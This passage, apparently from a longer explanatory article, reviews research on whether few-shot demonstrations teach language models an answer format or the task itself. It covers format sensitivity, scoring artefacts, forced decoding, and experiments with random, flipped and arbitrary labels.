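# Do large language models learn a format or a task from a few examples? Evidence from tests across datasets

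## Few-shot prompting, and how format can be told apart from task

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. It learns to do this in pretraining, when developers adjust the network's weights, the numbers inside it, using a very large body of text. To get an answer, a program gives the model a prompt, picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Most models the public uses have been trained further to follow instructions and are called instruction-tuned.

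Few-shot prompting, or in-context learning, means placing a few solved examples in the prompt before the item to solve, without changing the model's weights. Each example, called a demonstration, pairs an input with its output. Zero-shot prompting uses an instruction or a question without demonstrations. Demonstrations usually raise the model's score, and the most obvious explanation is that the model has learned the task from them.

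A base model given only the restaurant review "The soup was cold and the waiter was colder" will most likely continue the review, because that is what follows such sentences on the web. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, describe this as prompt ambiguity. They say a base model has trouble inferring the intended task from a short prompt, and that solved examples resolve the ambiguity. If three other reviews come first, each followed by "positive" or "negative", the next token will almost certainly be one of those two words, and the score goes up. But the demonstrations could have shown the model that the answer is one word long, which two words are allowed, or that the question is about the reviewer's opinion, or they could have taught it some skill at judging opinions. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.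 Much of the later argument is about whether demonstrations only identify a task the model can already do (task recognition) or teach it an input-output mapping it did not have (task learning).

### Format, task and dataset conventions

The task is the mapping from the content of the input to the correct content of the output, regardless of how either is written. The format is the surface form: the type of answer, the label words, the order of fields, the separators, a closing phrase such as "So the answer is". Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024), in *Mind Your Format*, divide a classification prompt into the wording around the input, the wording around the output, the separator between those two, and the separator between demonstrations. They combined a few ordinary choices for each part to get 216 formats for one dataset of film reviews, none of which changes the task. Across 21 models, a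 poor choice of format could reduce even the strongest to guessing, and the best formats for one model were often not the best for another, even within the same family.

A dataset also has conventions that belong neither to the format nor to the task in general. Its annotators may count a lukewarm three-star review as negative where another team would count it as positive, or its reference summaries may be chatty. These conventions matter most where a program scores free text by its overlap with a reference. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* by rewriting the outputs of demonstrations in more formal language while keeping their meaning. On SamSum, a set of chat conversations with short summaries, GPT-3 scored 26.4 zero-shot and 32.3 with the original demonstrations, but only 27.6 with the formal ones. About four fifths of the gain had come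 from matching the dataset's style, so the summaries produced with formal demonstrations were not necessarily worse.

Structured data makes the difference between content and format easy to see. A linearisation is a way of writing a table, a set of facts or some other structure as one string of text. Here is an invented restaurant with three attributes in three linearisations:

```
Attribute-value pairs
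name: Copper Kettle ; food: Thai ; area: riverside ; price: cheap

Triples (subject, relation, object)
(Copper Kettle, food, Thai)
(Copper Kettle, area, riverside)
(Copper Kettle, price, cheap)

Table row, with its header
name          | food | area      | price
Copper Kettle | Thai | riverside | cheap
```

The three formats have the same content, and a person asked for a one-sentence description would write the same sentence from any of them. They differ in which pieces of text are adjacent. The pairs put each value beside its label. The triples repeat the restaurant's name with every fact. The table gives each label once, in the header, so matching "price" to "cheap" requires counting positions.

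The layout of the input can matter a great deal to a model even when the prompt holds no demonstrations. In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) gave three small instruction-tuned models the same synthetic tables of 256 cells, written either row by row or column by column, and asked for one value from a given row. On tables with 64 rows and 4 columns, accuracy was 42 to 54 percentage points higher when the tables were written by rows. On tables with 4 rows and 64 columns, it was 35 to 59 points higher when they were written by columns. The errors followed the layout. When the 64-column tables were written by rows, one model picked a cell from the correct row 69% of the time but from the correct column only 4% of the time.

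Gaps that large come from extreme formats and models of three to four billion parameters, so they are probably near the top of the range. The effect is smaller, but still present, with larger models and more ordinary formats. *KG-LLM-Bench* (Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models the same sets of 200 triples in five formats. The models averaged 0.42 with JSON, a common notation for nested data, and 0.34 with JSON-LD, a variant that adds web identifiers and took about three times as many tokens. The best format again differed from model to model.

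Experiments that compare demonstrations should keep the test items fixed. If the linearisation of a test item changes along with that of the demonstrations, the item may become harder or easier for the model to process, which would change the score for a reason unrelated to learning from examples.

### The crossed design

Suppose the test items are restaurant reviews, written as "Text: ... Label: ..." with the labels "positive" and "negative". The test items come from the target dataset, and the demonstrations come from the source dataset. An experimenter can choose sources that share the target's format, its task, both or neither, and compare each with two baselines. The examples in this table are invented.

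| Demonstrations | Example | What the score would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot baseline) | An instruction only | What the model does unaided |
| Same format, same task, other dataset | Film reviews in the same layout with the same labels | A gap below the target baseline points to dataset conventions or subject matter |
| Same format, different task | Sums such as "3 - 8", labelled "negative" because the result is below zero | A gain means that format was enough to bring out an ability already there |
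| Different format, same task | Film reviews followed by "Verdict = good" or "Verdict = bad" | A gain means that something about the task carried over despite the change of surface |
| Different format, different task | Questions about capital cities, answered in full sentences | A gain points to something very general, such as that an answer should follow |
| From the target dataset (target baseline) | Other restaurant reviews from the same collection | The full benefit of demonstrations, whatever it consists of |

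The two middle rows matter most for telling format from task. If sums labelled positive or negative help a model classify restaurant reviews as much as real reviews do, the examples cannot be teaching it to judge opinions. Some researchers think this is usually the case and that models mostly infer a repeated format. Experiments with commonsense examples and arithmetic questions test this claim.

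However, the table's cells don't separate format from task as cleanly as they appear to. A model that has seen four demonstrations ending in "good" or "bad" may well judge the restaurant correctly and write "good", which a program looking for "positive" will mark as wrong. The score in the different-format, same-task cell then falls because the model copied the format, and an experimenter who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the task had failed to carry over. Different tasks can also overlap. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) attributes gains from demonstrations in another domain to shared reasoning structure, which is neither format nor quite the same task.

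### Recovered share

To compare results across datasets it helps to state how much of the ordinary few-shot gain survives the crossing. Write A_zero for zero-shot accuracy, A_target for accuracy with target-dataset demonstrations and A_cross for accuracy with source-dataset demonstrations. Then

recovered share = (A_cross - A_zero) / (A_target - A_zero).

Suppose zero-shot accuracy is 45%, and it rises to 74% with target demonstrations and to 65% with source demonstrations. The source demonstrations then recover 20 of the 29 points gained, or 69%. A share of 0 means the source demonstrations had no effect on accuracy, 1 means they helped as much as the target demonstrations, and a negative share means they lowered accuracy. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) used nearly the same ratio in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, reporting that demonstrations with only incorrect labels preserved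 92% to 100% of the improvement in three of four settings.

The recovered share is unreliable when its denominator, the gap between zero-shot and target accuracy, is small. Suppose zero-shot accuracy is 80% and target accuracy is 82%, on 200 test items. A source score of 81% gives a recovered share of 50%, while 79% gives minus 50% and 83% gives 150%. The standard error of each accuracy is nearly three points, so all three results could come from the same true accuracies. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case. On GSM8K, a test set of 1,319 grade-school word problems, Llama 3.1 8B made 183 errors zero-shot and 182 with eight demonstrations, so the denominator is one problem. Only 91 of the errors were the same in both conditions, so the demonstrations changed many answers even though average accuracy barely moved.

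A zero-shot score can also be low for reasons other than the model's ability at the task, which is a harder problem to notice. In the same study, the demonstrations contained a chain of thought (written intermediate reasoning before the final answer), and the prompt included an instruction to put the final answer in a typeset box. But the evaluation software took the last number in the output as the answer, wherever the box was. Zero-shot outputs often failed this check and few-shot outputs often passed it, so demonstrations appeared to improve arithmetic.

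Cheng and colleagues changed the software to read the box, and zero-shot accuracy rose above few-shot accuracy. That first comparison somewhat favored zero-shot prompting because they corrected only the zero-shot score. But after they corrected every condition, the stronger recent models still did no better with eight demonstrations than with none in most configurations. A recovered share computed before the correction would have looked normal. After the correction, its denominator is around zero or negative in those configurations, so the ratio is meaningless.

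With the corrected scoring, demonstrations still clearly helped Llama 2 7B, Qwen-7B and the small Llama 3.2 1B, so these models' gains did not come only from where the number appeared in the output. This limits how far the result applies to older experiments.

### Readable answers and correct answers

Format compliance is the share of outputs that the scoring program can read as an answer of the required form, and it can affect a model's score. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions zero-shot. The program can read 60 of the answers, and 45 are correct. When the model is given demonstrations, the program can read 98 of its answers, and 74 are correct.

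| | Readable | Correct | Accuracy over all 100 | Accuracy among readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 60 | 45 | 45% | 75% |
| With demonstrations | 98 | 74 | 74% | 75.5% |

Overall accuracy rises by 29 points, a large gain, but accuracy among readable answers rises by only half a point. If the model had still been right on three in four readable answers, it would have gotten 73.5 of the 98 correct, and it got 74. By this calculation, the demonstrations taught the model how to format its answers.

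But the account assumes that the 40 unreadable answers were about as good as the 60 readable ones, which may not be true. A model is perhaps more likely to answer plainly when a question is easy and to ramble or hedge when it is hard, in which case the readable answers come from the easier items. If the model would have got only half of the hard items right with properly written answers, then 19 of the 38 newly readable answers should be correct. If the original 60 still contribute 45 correct answers, the actual number is 29, and the demonstrations have produced ten correct answers that format cannot explain. The same four totals are consistent both with this explanation and with one in which the demonstrations improved only the format.

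Comparing the output for each item with and without examples helps somewhat to separate format from task. Long and colleagues sorted every output into one of three groups: outside the permitted set of labels (such as "neutral" when the choice is positive or negative), inside the set but in a wording that the program missed, or inside the set and readable. They credited correct answers that moved from the first group to the third to "label space", and those that moved from the second to the third to "label format", in each case subtracting correct answers that moved the other way. The rest of the gain, "discrimination", was the number of readable answers that went from wrong to right minus the number that went from right to wrong. Across nine classification datasets and four models, label space and label format were always positive and made up a large part of the gain. Discrimination was small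 and unstable, and on every dataset it was negative for at least one model.

This is good evidence that format accounts for much of the gain, but the method is biased towards that conclusion. When an unreadable answer becomes correct, the method counts it as a gain from format, even if the answer without demonstrations would still have been wrong had it been readable. In the invented example, all 29 points would count as gains from format, including the ten that come from the task under the second explanation.

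Long and colleagues avoided this problem in another check in the same study, where they added a sentence listing the permitted labels to the zero-shot prompt. For ChatGPT and GPT-3, this sentence alone made every answer readable, and adding demonstrations then barely improved accuracy. A zero-shot prompt without such a sentence is a weak baseline, and a recovered share measured against it will mostly reflect how well the source demonstrations convey the answer format.

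In real tests, how often a scoring program fails to read a model's answer depends on the task and on how strict the program is. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, told 36 instruction-tuned models, zero-shot, to end with "Final answer:" and the answer, then scored the results with a pattern-matching program. On open-ended mathematics, Llama-3 70B missed the required form more than 60% of the time. The scoring lowered its accuracy by 30.4 points, 29.0 of them because the program could not find the answer. On multiple-choice questions, most mid-sized and large models had almost no such failures.

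A model can also follow the required format perfectly and still score badly. In the same study, Gemma-3 27B lost 28.7 points on questions about a given passage, and almost none of that loss came from unreadable answers. The scoring program found the answers but rejected them, often because they were wordier than the reference.

The problem of unreadable answers nearly disappears for current chat models when answers are extracted leniently. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that a language model and a set of fallback patterns together extracted an answer from 99.9% of about 102,000 responses. The study excludes the rest from its scores, which is harmless at one in a thousand. Excluding 40 in 100 would again raise the question of whether the scored items were easier than the rest.

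### Forced decoding

Where the possible answers form a short list, an experimenter can avoid unreadable answers altogether. Forced decoding, which evaluation papers usually call log-likelihood scoring, does not let the model write freely. The program takes each permitted answer in turn, asks how probable the model makes it as a continuation of the prompt, and chooses the likeliest. For an answer a made of tokens a1, a2 and so on, after a prompt x, the score is

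log P(a1 | x) + log P(a2 | x, a1) + ...

Forced decoding restricts the model to the permitted answers, so format compliance is 100% with or without demonstrations. If the few-shot gain disappears under this restriction, it came from correcting format failures, but if it remains, it needs another explanation.

Summing the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens favours short answers, because each further token lowers the sum. Suppose the question is what the Copper Kettle serves, and "Thai" scores -2.0 while "Modern European" scores -6.0. The raw scores favour "Thai", but dividing them by the number of characters, 4 and 15, gives -0.5 and -0.4, which favours "Modern European". Qian and colleagues compare this correction with one that subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question, to offset answers that are likely whatever the question is. They also compare three prompt layouts.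 In the cloze form, the prompt omits the alternatives and the model scores each full answer. In the multiple-choice form, the prompt lists the answers with letters and the model scores only the letters. In a hybrid form, the prompt lists the answers without letters and the model scores each one in full. The cloze form gave the more useful signal for models of two billion parameters, and the multiple-choice form became increasingly competitive with larger models.

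Format still matters under forced decoding. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) scored several base models zero-shot on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. Switching from cloze to lettered options raised Mixtral 8x7B's accuracy from 56.7% to 81.3% but lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's from 38.0% to 26.6%, about what guessing would give. No answer was unreadable in any of these runs. Voronov and colleagues' standard method also picked the likeliest label, and accuracy still varied widely with the template. Forced decoding ensures that the model gives a permitted answer, but a familiar or unfamiliar layout can still affect the probabilities of those answers, and demonstrations can still help with that.

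A version that needs less computation uses only the probabilities for the first token of the reply, and it can fail with chat models. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes replies that open with "I believe", where the letter probabilities at that position mean little, and replies that open with "A" as the English article, not as an answer choice. Choosing from a list is also easier than writing an answer. According to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), recent models score considerably lower when they have to write the answer themselves. Biderman and colleagues also point out that many commercial services do not disclose the probabilities needed for the calculation.

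A description of the Copper Kettle has no fixed list of permitted answers. An experimenter can constrain the model to produce only text of a given form, such as a valid triple, but requiring an ordinary sentence rules out very little, so the scoring method has to account for wording and dataset conventions directly. Classification is an easier place to start. Min and colleagues chose the most likely label from a fixed set in every condition, including the one without demonstrations, so none of the gains they measured can come from the model merely producing more answers that could be scored.

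## Examples with random labels

If demonstrations teach a model how to judge reviews, wrongly labelled reviews should teach it to judge them badly. Min and colleagues tested this by keeping the input of every demonstration and drawing its label at random from the permitted set, so that "positive" might follow "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude". In a two-label task, about half of these labels will be right by chance, but they don't depend on whether the review is good or bad.

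The experiments used six language models, from GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. Each model was run with two methods, direct and channel, and the results were counted as 12 models. The direct method computes the probability of each label given the input. The channel method computes the probability of the input given each label, and chooses the label that makes the input most probable. The test items came from 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple choice, though the two largest models ran on only six of them. Each prompt normally held 16 demonstrations.

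Min and colleagues and the researchers who replied to them all tested models released between 2019 and 2023. These models are much weaker than those of 2026, and several of the reported effects change with model size.

Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and demonstrations with random labels usually still beat having no demonstrations by a wide margin. The drop stayed small when Min and colleagues used templates written by hand for each dataset, and in most cases when they changed the number of demonstrations. Scores hardly rose beyond eight demonstrations, whether the labels were correct or random. In ordinary training, more labelled examples usually keep helping, so these models probably took something from the prompt that a few examples are enough to convey.

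Part of this small loss came from changing how often each label appeared. When Min and colleagues drew the random labels at their true frequencies, GPT-J (a model with six billion parameters) lost 3.5 points instead of 5.0 with the channel method.

They also tried labels that were always wrong, and these preserved most of the gain in three of four settings. In the fourth, GPT-J on classification, wrong labels lowered the score by nearly 10 points, but the model still did better than with no demonstrations. In a two-label task, labels that are always wrong follow a consistent rule, the reverse of the correct one. A model that learned this rule from the prompt would do worse than guessing. These models did not do worse than guessing, so they must have relied mostly on a link they already had between reviews and label words.

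However, the averages include some cases where scores had little room to fall, because several of the models were no better than guessing on many classification datasets with the direct method, even with correct labels. The averages also obscure some large drops. On a dataset of sentences from financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by almost 14 points.

### Taking the demonstrations apart

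If correct labels matter so little, something else in the demonstrations must be helping. Min and colleagues tested what it might be on nine of the datasets, using GPT-J and MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large trained further on many few-shot tasks. The demonstrations in this table are invented.

| Change to the demonstrations | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels only | "The soup was cold." / positive | The point of comparison for the next two rows |
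| Input text from an unrelated corpus | "The council will repave the bridge in May." / positive | 3 to 16 points lower, except for MetaICL with the direct method |
| Random English words as labels | "The soup was cold." / lantern | Direct method: 5 to 16 points lower. Channel method: 0 to 2 points lower, sometimes higher |
| Labels removed | "The soup was cold." "The waiter smiled." | About the same as no demonstrations, or worse |
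| Inputs removed | positive, negative, negative | About the same as no demonstrations, or worse |

Min and colleagues took the unrelated sentences from a collection of web news articles, choosing ones about as long as the test item. On multiple-choice questions with the direct method, GPT-J did worse with these demonstrations than with none. Min and colleagues think that text resembling the test item helps because it makes the prompt more like ordinary language modelling in pretraining, where the text before a passage usually resembles the passage.

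This was an early and severe test of demonstrations from another distribution. The news sentences had random labels, so they were not examples of any task. In terms of the crossed design, they shared only the target's format. The loss shows that unfamiliar input text can hurt performance, but we can't infer from it how well correctly labelled film reviews would prepare a model for restaurant reviews.

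The two methods differ in the third row because only the direct method requires the model to produce a label. With that method, the model has to assign a probability to "positive" after seeing examples labeled only with words such as "lantern". The channel method doesn't require this, so its performance drops little when the examples lack the real labels.

The last two rows show that the alternation of inputs and labels matters in itself. When the demonstrations paired news sentences with random labels from the right set, MetaICL with the direct method kept 95% of its few-shot gain in classification and 82% in multiple choice. When the demonstrations paired real inputs with random English words, the channel models kept between 75% and 87%. Deleting the uninformative half gave significantly worse results than filling it with something irrelevant. Min and colleagues suggest that a sequence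 of pairs leads the model to complete the last pair in the same way. Another variant, which repeated the test input in every demonstration with a random label each time, did worse than most of the others, perhaps because text repeated so exactly looks like part of the separator.

Min and colleagues use "format" only for the pairing of inputs with labels, and treat the label words separately. If the label words also count as format, their results suggest that demonstrations teach even less about the task.

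### Demonstrations as evidence about the task

Min and colleagues conclude that the models had learned in pretraining to associate a good review with the word "positive", and that demonstrations prompted them to use this association. Xie, Liang and colleagues had already formalized this idea mathematically in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021).

Xie and colleagues start from the idea that the sentences of a document are related. A short biography, for example, often goes from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. A model that infers from the first sentences that the document is a biography will predict the later ones better. Xie and colleagues call such a hidden property of a document a latent concept. The prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" gives evidence for the same concept even though it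 isn't a natural document, and the concept makes "Polish" the likely next word.

Xie and colleagues write the prediction as an integral over all concepts. When the concepts are separate items, it becomes a sum, as in *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024):

P(output | prompt) = sum over every concept c of P(output | c, prompt) × P(c | prompt)

The left side is the probability that the model assigns to an output after reading the prompt. On the right, P(output | c, prompt) is the probability of that output if the concept is c. In this account, the model learns this probability in pretraining. P(c | prompt) is the probability that c is the right concept, given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to P(prompt | c) × P(c), which is how well the concept accounts for the prompt times how common the concept was in pretraining. Demonstrations change the prediction mainly by changing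 P(c | prompt).

An invented example shows why wrong labels might reduce accuracy so little. Suppose only two concepts could explain what follows a restaurant review. In the first, the next word gives the review's sentiment, and the correct label has a probability of 0.9 and the wrong label 0.1. In the second, the next word names the type of food, and "positive" and "negative" each have a probability of 0.01. Before any demonstrations, the sentiment concept has a probability of 1%, so the probability of the correct label is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 2%.

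A correctly labelled demonstration is 90 times as probable under the judging concept as under the food concept. Two of them raise the probability of the judging concept to about 99%, and that of the correct label for the test item to about 89%. A wrongly labelled demonstration is still ten times as probable under the judging concept, because people who name types of food hardly ever write "positive". It takes four of these to raise the probability of the judging concept to 99%, and the model then gives the correct label just as often, even though the wrong demonstrations taught it nothing about how to do the task.

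A third concept could be judging in reverse, which gives the wrong label a probability of 0.9. Each wrong demonstration multiplies its odds relative to ordinary judging by nine, so even if it starts out a million times less probable, seven wrong demonstrations make it the more probable of the two. With random labels, the right and wrong demonstrations roughly cancel out, and ordinary judging stays far more probable. The same formula can therefore predict that labels hardly matter or that they matter a great deal, depending on which concepts the model has available and how many demonstrations it is given.

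Xie and colleagues proved a result of this kind for an artificial language. They assumed that a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each one, generates every document, and that the concept sets the probabilities of the moves. After n demonstrations, the weight of a rival concept relative to the correct one is

exp(n × r), where r = (1/n) × log [P(prompt | rival) / P(prompt | correct concept)].

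If r settles at a negative value, the rival concept's weight shrinks exponentially, leaving only the correct concept. But the joins between demonstrations are unnatural, since few biographies go from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof therefore requires the total evidence from the tokens in each demonstration to outweigh the disturbance from the joins. Longer demonstrations make this easier, and both the inputs and the labels provide evidence. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that the input text matters even when the labels are random.

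Xie and colleagues then trained small networks on synthetic text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. It did not rise when they trained on only one concept, or when the demonstrations came from five concepts absent from training. If large models behave the same way, demonstrations can help a model identify a task it learned in training but can't teach it a new one.

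But results from a network trained on five concepts are weak evidence about a model trained on much of the web, which might combine familiar concepts into something new. The word "concept" is also very broad. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) counts any hidden information that helps with prediction as a concept, and *In-context learning and Occam's razor* includes everything from writing style to the parameters of a task. "A one-word answer comes next" could be a concept, and so could "judge the reviewer's opinion". The formula describes how a model might choose between possibilities, but doesn't specify whether it chooses a format, a task or both. Experiments can test the narrower claim that models can only choose among tasks they have already learned.

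### When correct labels matter

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied that the small average loss depended on the choice of datasets and settings. On one hate speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy was up to 80 points lower with labels that were always wrong than with correct ones. Random labels also did visibly more harm when they repeated the comparison with the direct method instead of the channel method, accuracy instead of an F1 score (which gives rare labels more weight), and 17 datasets instead of five.

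To put a number on this, they varied the percentage of correct labels, s, and fitted a straight line to the resulting accuracy, y:

y = b0 + b1 × s

The slope b1 is the sensitivity to labels. Across the 17 datasets it was 0.309, so accuracy fell by about 31 percentage points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. For individual datasets it ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. Yoo and colleagues also calculated the share of the few-shot gain that disappears when the labels are random, which is one minus the recovered share for randomly labelled demonstrations.

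The 80-point gap probably exaggerates how much GPT-J learned from the labels. Suppose that 14 of 16 demonstrations are labeled "not hate" and two are labeled "hate". Reversing every label leaves 14 labeled "hate". A model that tends to repeat the most common label in the prompt will now be wrong about most test items, even if its answers don't depend on which text had which label. Yoo and colleagues checked for this by balancing the labels in the demonstrations for datasets of this kind. Sensitivity fell but was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, so label frequency explains only part of the effect.

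Their most useful finding for interpreting Min and colleagues' results is that the datasets with a sensitivity below 0.1 were mostly ones where the models hardly beat guessing even with correct labels. A small loss from random labels can therefore mean either that the model didn't need the labels or that it couldn't do the task in either condition. Sensitivity was also lower with the channel method and with prompts that described the task in more detail. The effect of more detailed prompts makes sense if demonstrations and instructions provide the same information.

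In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), Kossen, Gal and Rainforth identified another reason why the loss looked small. Accuracy depends only on which label is most probable, so a model that gives the correct label a probability of 95% scores the same as one that gives it 55%. They instead measured the average log-probability of the correct label. They tested models from the LLaMA, Llama 2 and Falcon families on nine tasks, with every number of demonstrations from zero to the most that fit in the prompt.

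When a model did better than guessing with correctly labelled demonstrations, random labels almost always significantly lowered the log-probability it gave the correct answer. For Llama 2 70B, the drop was 0.51 on sentences from film reviews and 0.80 on news topics, but only 0.04 on recognising paraphrases. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct answer with random labels was about 60%, 45% and 96% of its probability with correct labels. The effect grew with the number of demonstrations and was greater in larger models. Min and colleagues had mostly used 16 demonstrations, and only one of their models had more than 20 billion parameters.

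Log-probability can fall without a loss of ability, though. If the labels in a prompt are random, the next label is close to unpredictable, and a good predictor should become less certain. Kossen and colleagues found that the models spread their probability more evenly over the labels as the random demonstrations accumulated. These models could have classified the reviews as well as before and just been less certain of the labels. Either way, their predictions depended on how the prompt paired inputs with labels, so it can't be true in general that models ignore the pairing.

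### Flipped and arbitrary labels

Flipped labels contradict what the label words mean, whereas random labels only remove the link between inputs and labels. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped a growing share of the labels in the demonstrations and left the test items unchanged. On a two-label task, a model that follows the demonstrations should fall below 50% accuracy once more than half the labels are flipped. They used 16 demonstrations for each label, or 32 in a two-label task, twice as many as Min and colleagues normally used.

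Text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models, scored 90.3% on average with correct labels and 22.5% with every label flipped. Small models' scores hardly changed, and none of the original GPT-3 models fell further than about the level of guessing. Wei and colleagues conclude that only large models can override the usual meaning of labels, and that this is compatible with what Min and colleagues saw in smaller ones.

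Kossen and colleagues disagree with both parts of this conclusion. In their experiments, even small models changed their predictions when labels were flipped, and large models did not fully override the labels' usual meanings. Most models learned to predict flipped labels better than chance, but they remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and adding examples stopped narrowing this gap well before the prompt was full. Telling the model that the labels were flipped helped when there were few examples but made no difference once there were more.

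A strong preference that demonstrations can outweigh but not remove would produce both sets of results. If text-davinci-002 had reversed all its answers, its accuracy would have dropped to 9.7%, because every answer that had been right would have become wrong. It actually dropped to 22.5%, a large but incomplete reversal. Wei and colleagues asked whether accuracy fell below 50%, while Kossen and colleagues asked whether the model's original preference disappeared completely.

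Instruction tuning complicates the effect of size. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM, a base model from Google, with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. With flipped labels, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, but Flan-PaLM's never fell meaningfully below random guessing. Yet text-davinci-002, which was also instruction-tuned, followed flipped labels more closely than PaLM did. The effect of instruction tuning must depend on how it is done, or on other differences between the models that outsiders could not see.

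Kossen and colleagues also changed the rule partway through a prompt. Half of the demonstrations had ordinary labels and half had flipped ones, with the ordinary labels first in some prompts and the flipped ones first in others. The models favoured whichever rule was nearer to the test item. Xie and colleagues' small networks were also sensitive to order, with accuracy differing by 10 to 40 points between arrangements of the same four demonstrations. In the invented example of the two concepts, order would make no difference because each demonstration multiplies the odds, so if models do something like Bayesian inference, they do it imperfectly.

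Flipped labels conflict with the model's existing knowledge. To remove the conflict, Wei and colleagues replaced "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar", which have no connection to the task, so the model has to learn what they stand for from the demonstrations. Compared with natural labels, this greatly reduced the accuracy of small models but had very little effect on large ones. On RTE, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored at chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters and well above chance with 540 billion. Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM with these labels, by 9.6 points at the smallest size. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have made the models better at learning new labels but less likely to override the meaning of familiar ones.

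Success with "foo" and "bar" still requires little learning. A model that can already tell good reviews from bad ones only has to find out which word goes with which group, and there are just two possibilities. Two other experiments required more. In one, Wei and colleagues gave models lists of 16 whole numbers, with each list labelled by whether a hidden linear formula put it above or below a threshold. The largest model they tested on this task, code-davinci-002, beat guessing by 19 points, and smaller ones beat it by no more than 9.

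The clearest evidence in this exchange that demonstrations can teach something about a task comes from a test by Kossen and colleagues. They took private messages that two of them had written to each other and asked models which of the two had written each one. The messages could not have been in the pretraining data, and no model could have known the two writing styles beforehand. All the Llama 2 models did better than guessing and improved with more demonstrations. Of all the models tested, only the instruction-tuned Falcon 7B failed. The models already knew the general idea of telling writers apart, as a defender of the Bayesian account could point out, but they must have learned the difference between these two writers from the prompt.

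### Task recognition and task learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, proposed that both sides were describing something real. Task recognition, in their account, can depend on which inputs and which labels appear, but not on how they are paired:

P(label | test input, pairs) = P(label | test input, inputs, labels)

Task learning depends on which label is paired with each input. Researchers have linked task learning and format learning to partly different attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text.

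To separate them, Pan and colleagues ran three conditions on 16 classification datasets with models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families, using 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations. In the abstract condition, the labels were numbers, letters or symbols. They found that even these had associations, and "0" tended to be associated with negative, so they reassigned the symbols to labels for every prompt.

| Condition | Labels in the demonstrations | What can help the model | With larger models | With more demonstrations |
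|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Correct, in natural words | Recognition and learning | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises |
| Random | Natural words, drawn at random | Recognition | Roughly flat | Roughly flat |
| Abstract | Arbitrary symbols, used consistently | Learning | Accuracy rises steeply | Accuracy rises in large models, hardly at all in small ones |

Even the smallest models could recognize the task. With eight randomly labelled demonstrations, the 350-million-parameter version of GPT-3 scored about 10 points above chance, and an OPT model of the same size scored about 5 points above. Using larger models or more demonstrations didn't improve these results much. Abstract labels gave worse results than random ones in small models or with few demonstrations, but better results in the largest models with 32 demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, OPT-66B and the largest GPT-3 did as well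 with abstract labels as with correct natural ones. LLaMA-65B improved similarly with abstract labels but didn't quite match its results with correct natural ones.

Differences in model size and prompt length explain much of the disagreement over random labels. Most of the models Min et al. tested had 13 billion parameters or fewer, and most of their prompts held 16 demonstrations. Under those conditions, accuracy comes mostly from recognizing the task. Wei et al. and Kossen et al. used larger models, longer prompts or both. The task also matters. Accuracy with abstract labels rose faster for judging sentiment than for the harder task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

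The conditions don't perfectly separate recognising a task from learning one. In the gold and random conditions, the templates contained wording such as "Is this hate speech?", so some of the recognition that Pan and colleagues attribute to the demonstrations may come from the test question alone. The abstract condition, like the "foo" and "bar" labels, requires the model to use a new name for a distinction it may already be able to make. Pan and colleagues accept that matching a new pattern to a concept from pretraining could be called an advanced form of recognition. So the boundary between recognition and learning is partly a matter of definition, except in cases like the private messages, where the distinction is new.

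If these trends continue, correct labels should affect a 2026 model's performance more than they affected GPT-J's. This extrapolation is uncertain, partly because instruction tuning made Flan-PaLM rely more on the usual meanings of labels, and nearly all widely used models are now instruction-tuned. Stronger models may also gain nothing from demonstrations, as was often true of recent models on grade-school arithmetic, and then there would be no improvement to attribute to either recognizing the task or learning it.

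### When the model writes its own answer

Min et al. and Pan et al. compared the probabilities of permitted labels. But people usually let chat models write freely, so the demonstrations also have to show the model what to write. Long et al. studied this case with four instruction-tuned models and five demonstrations per prompt.

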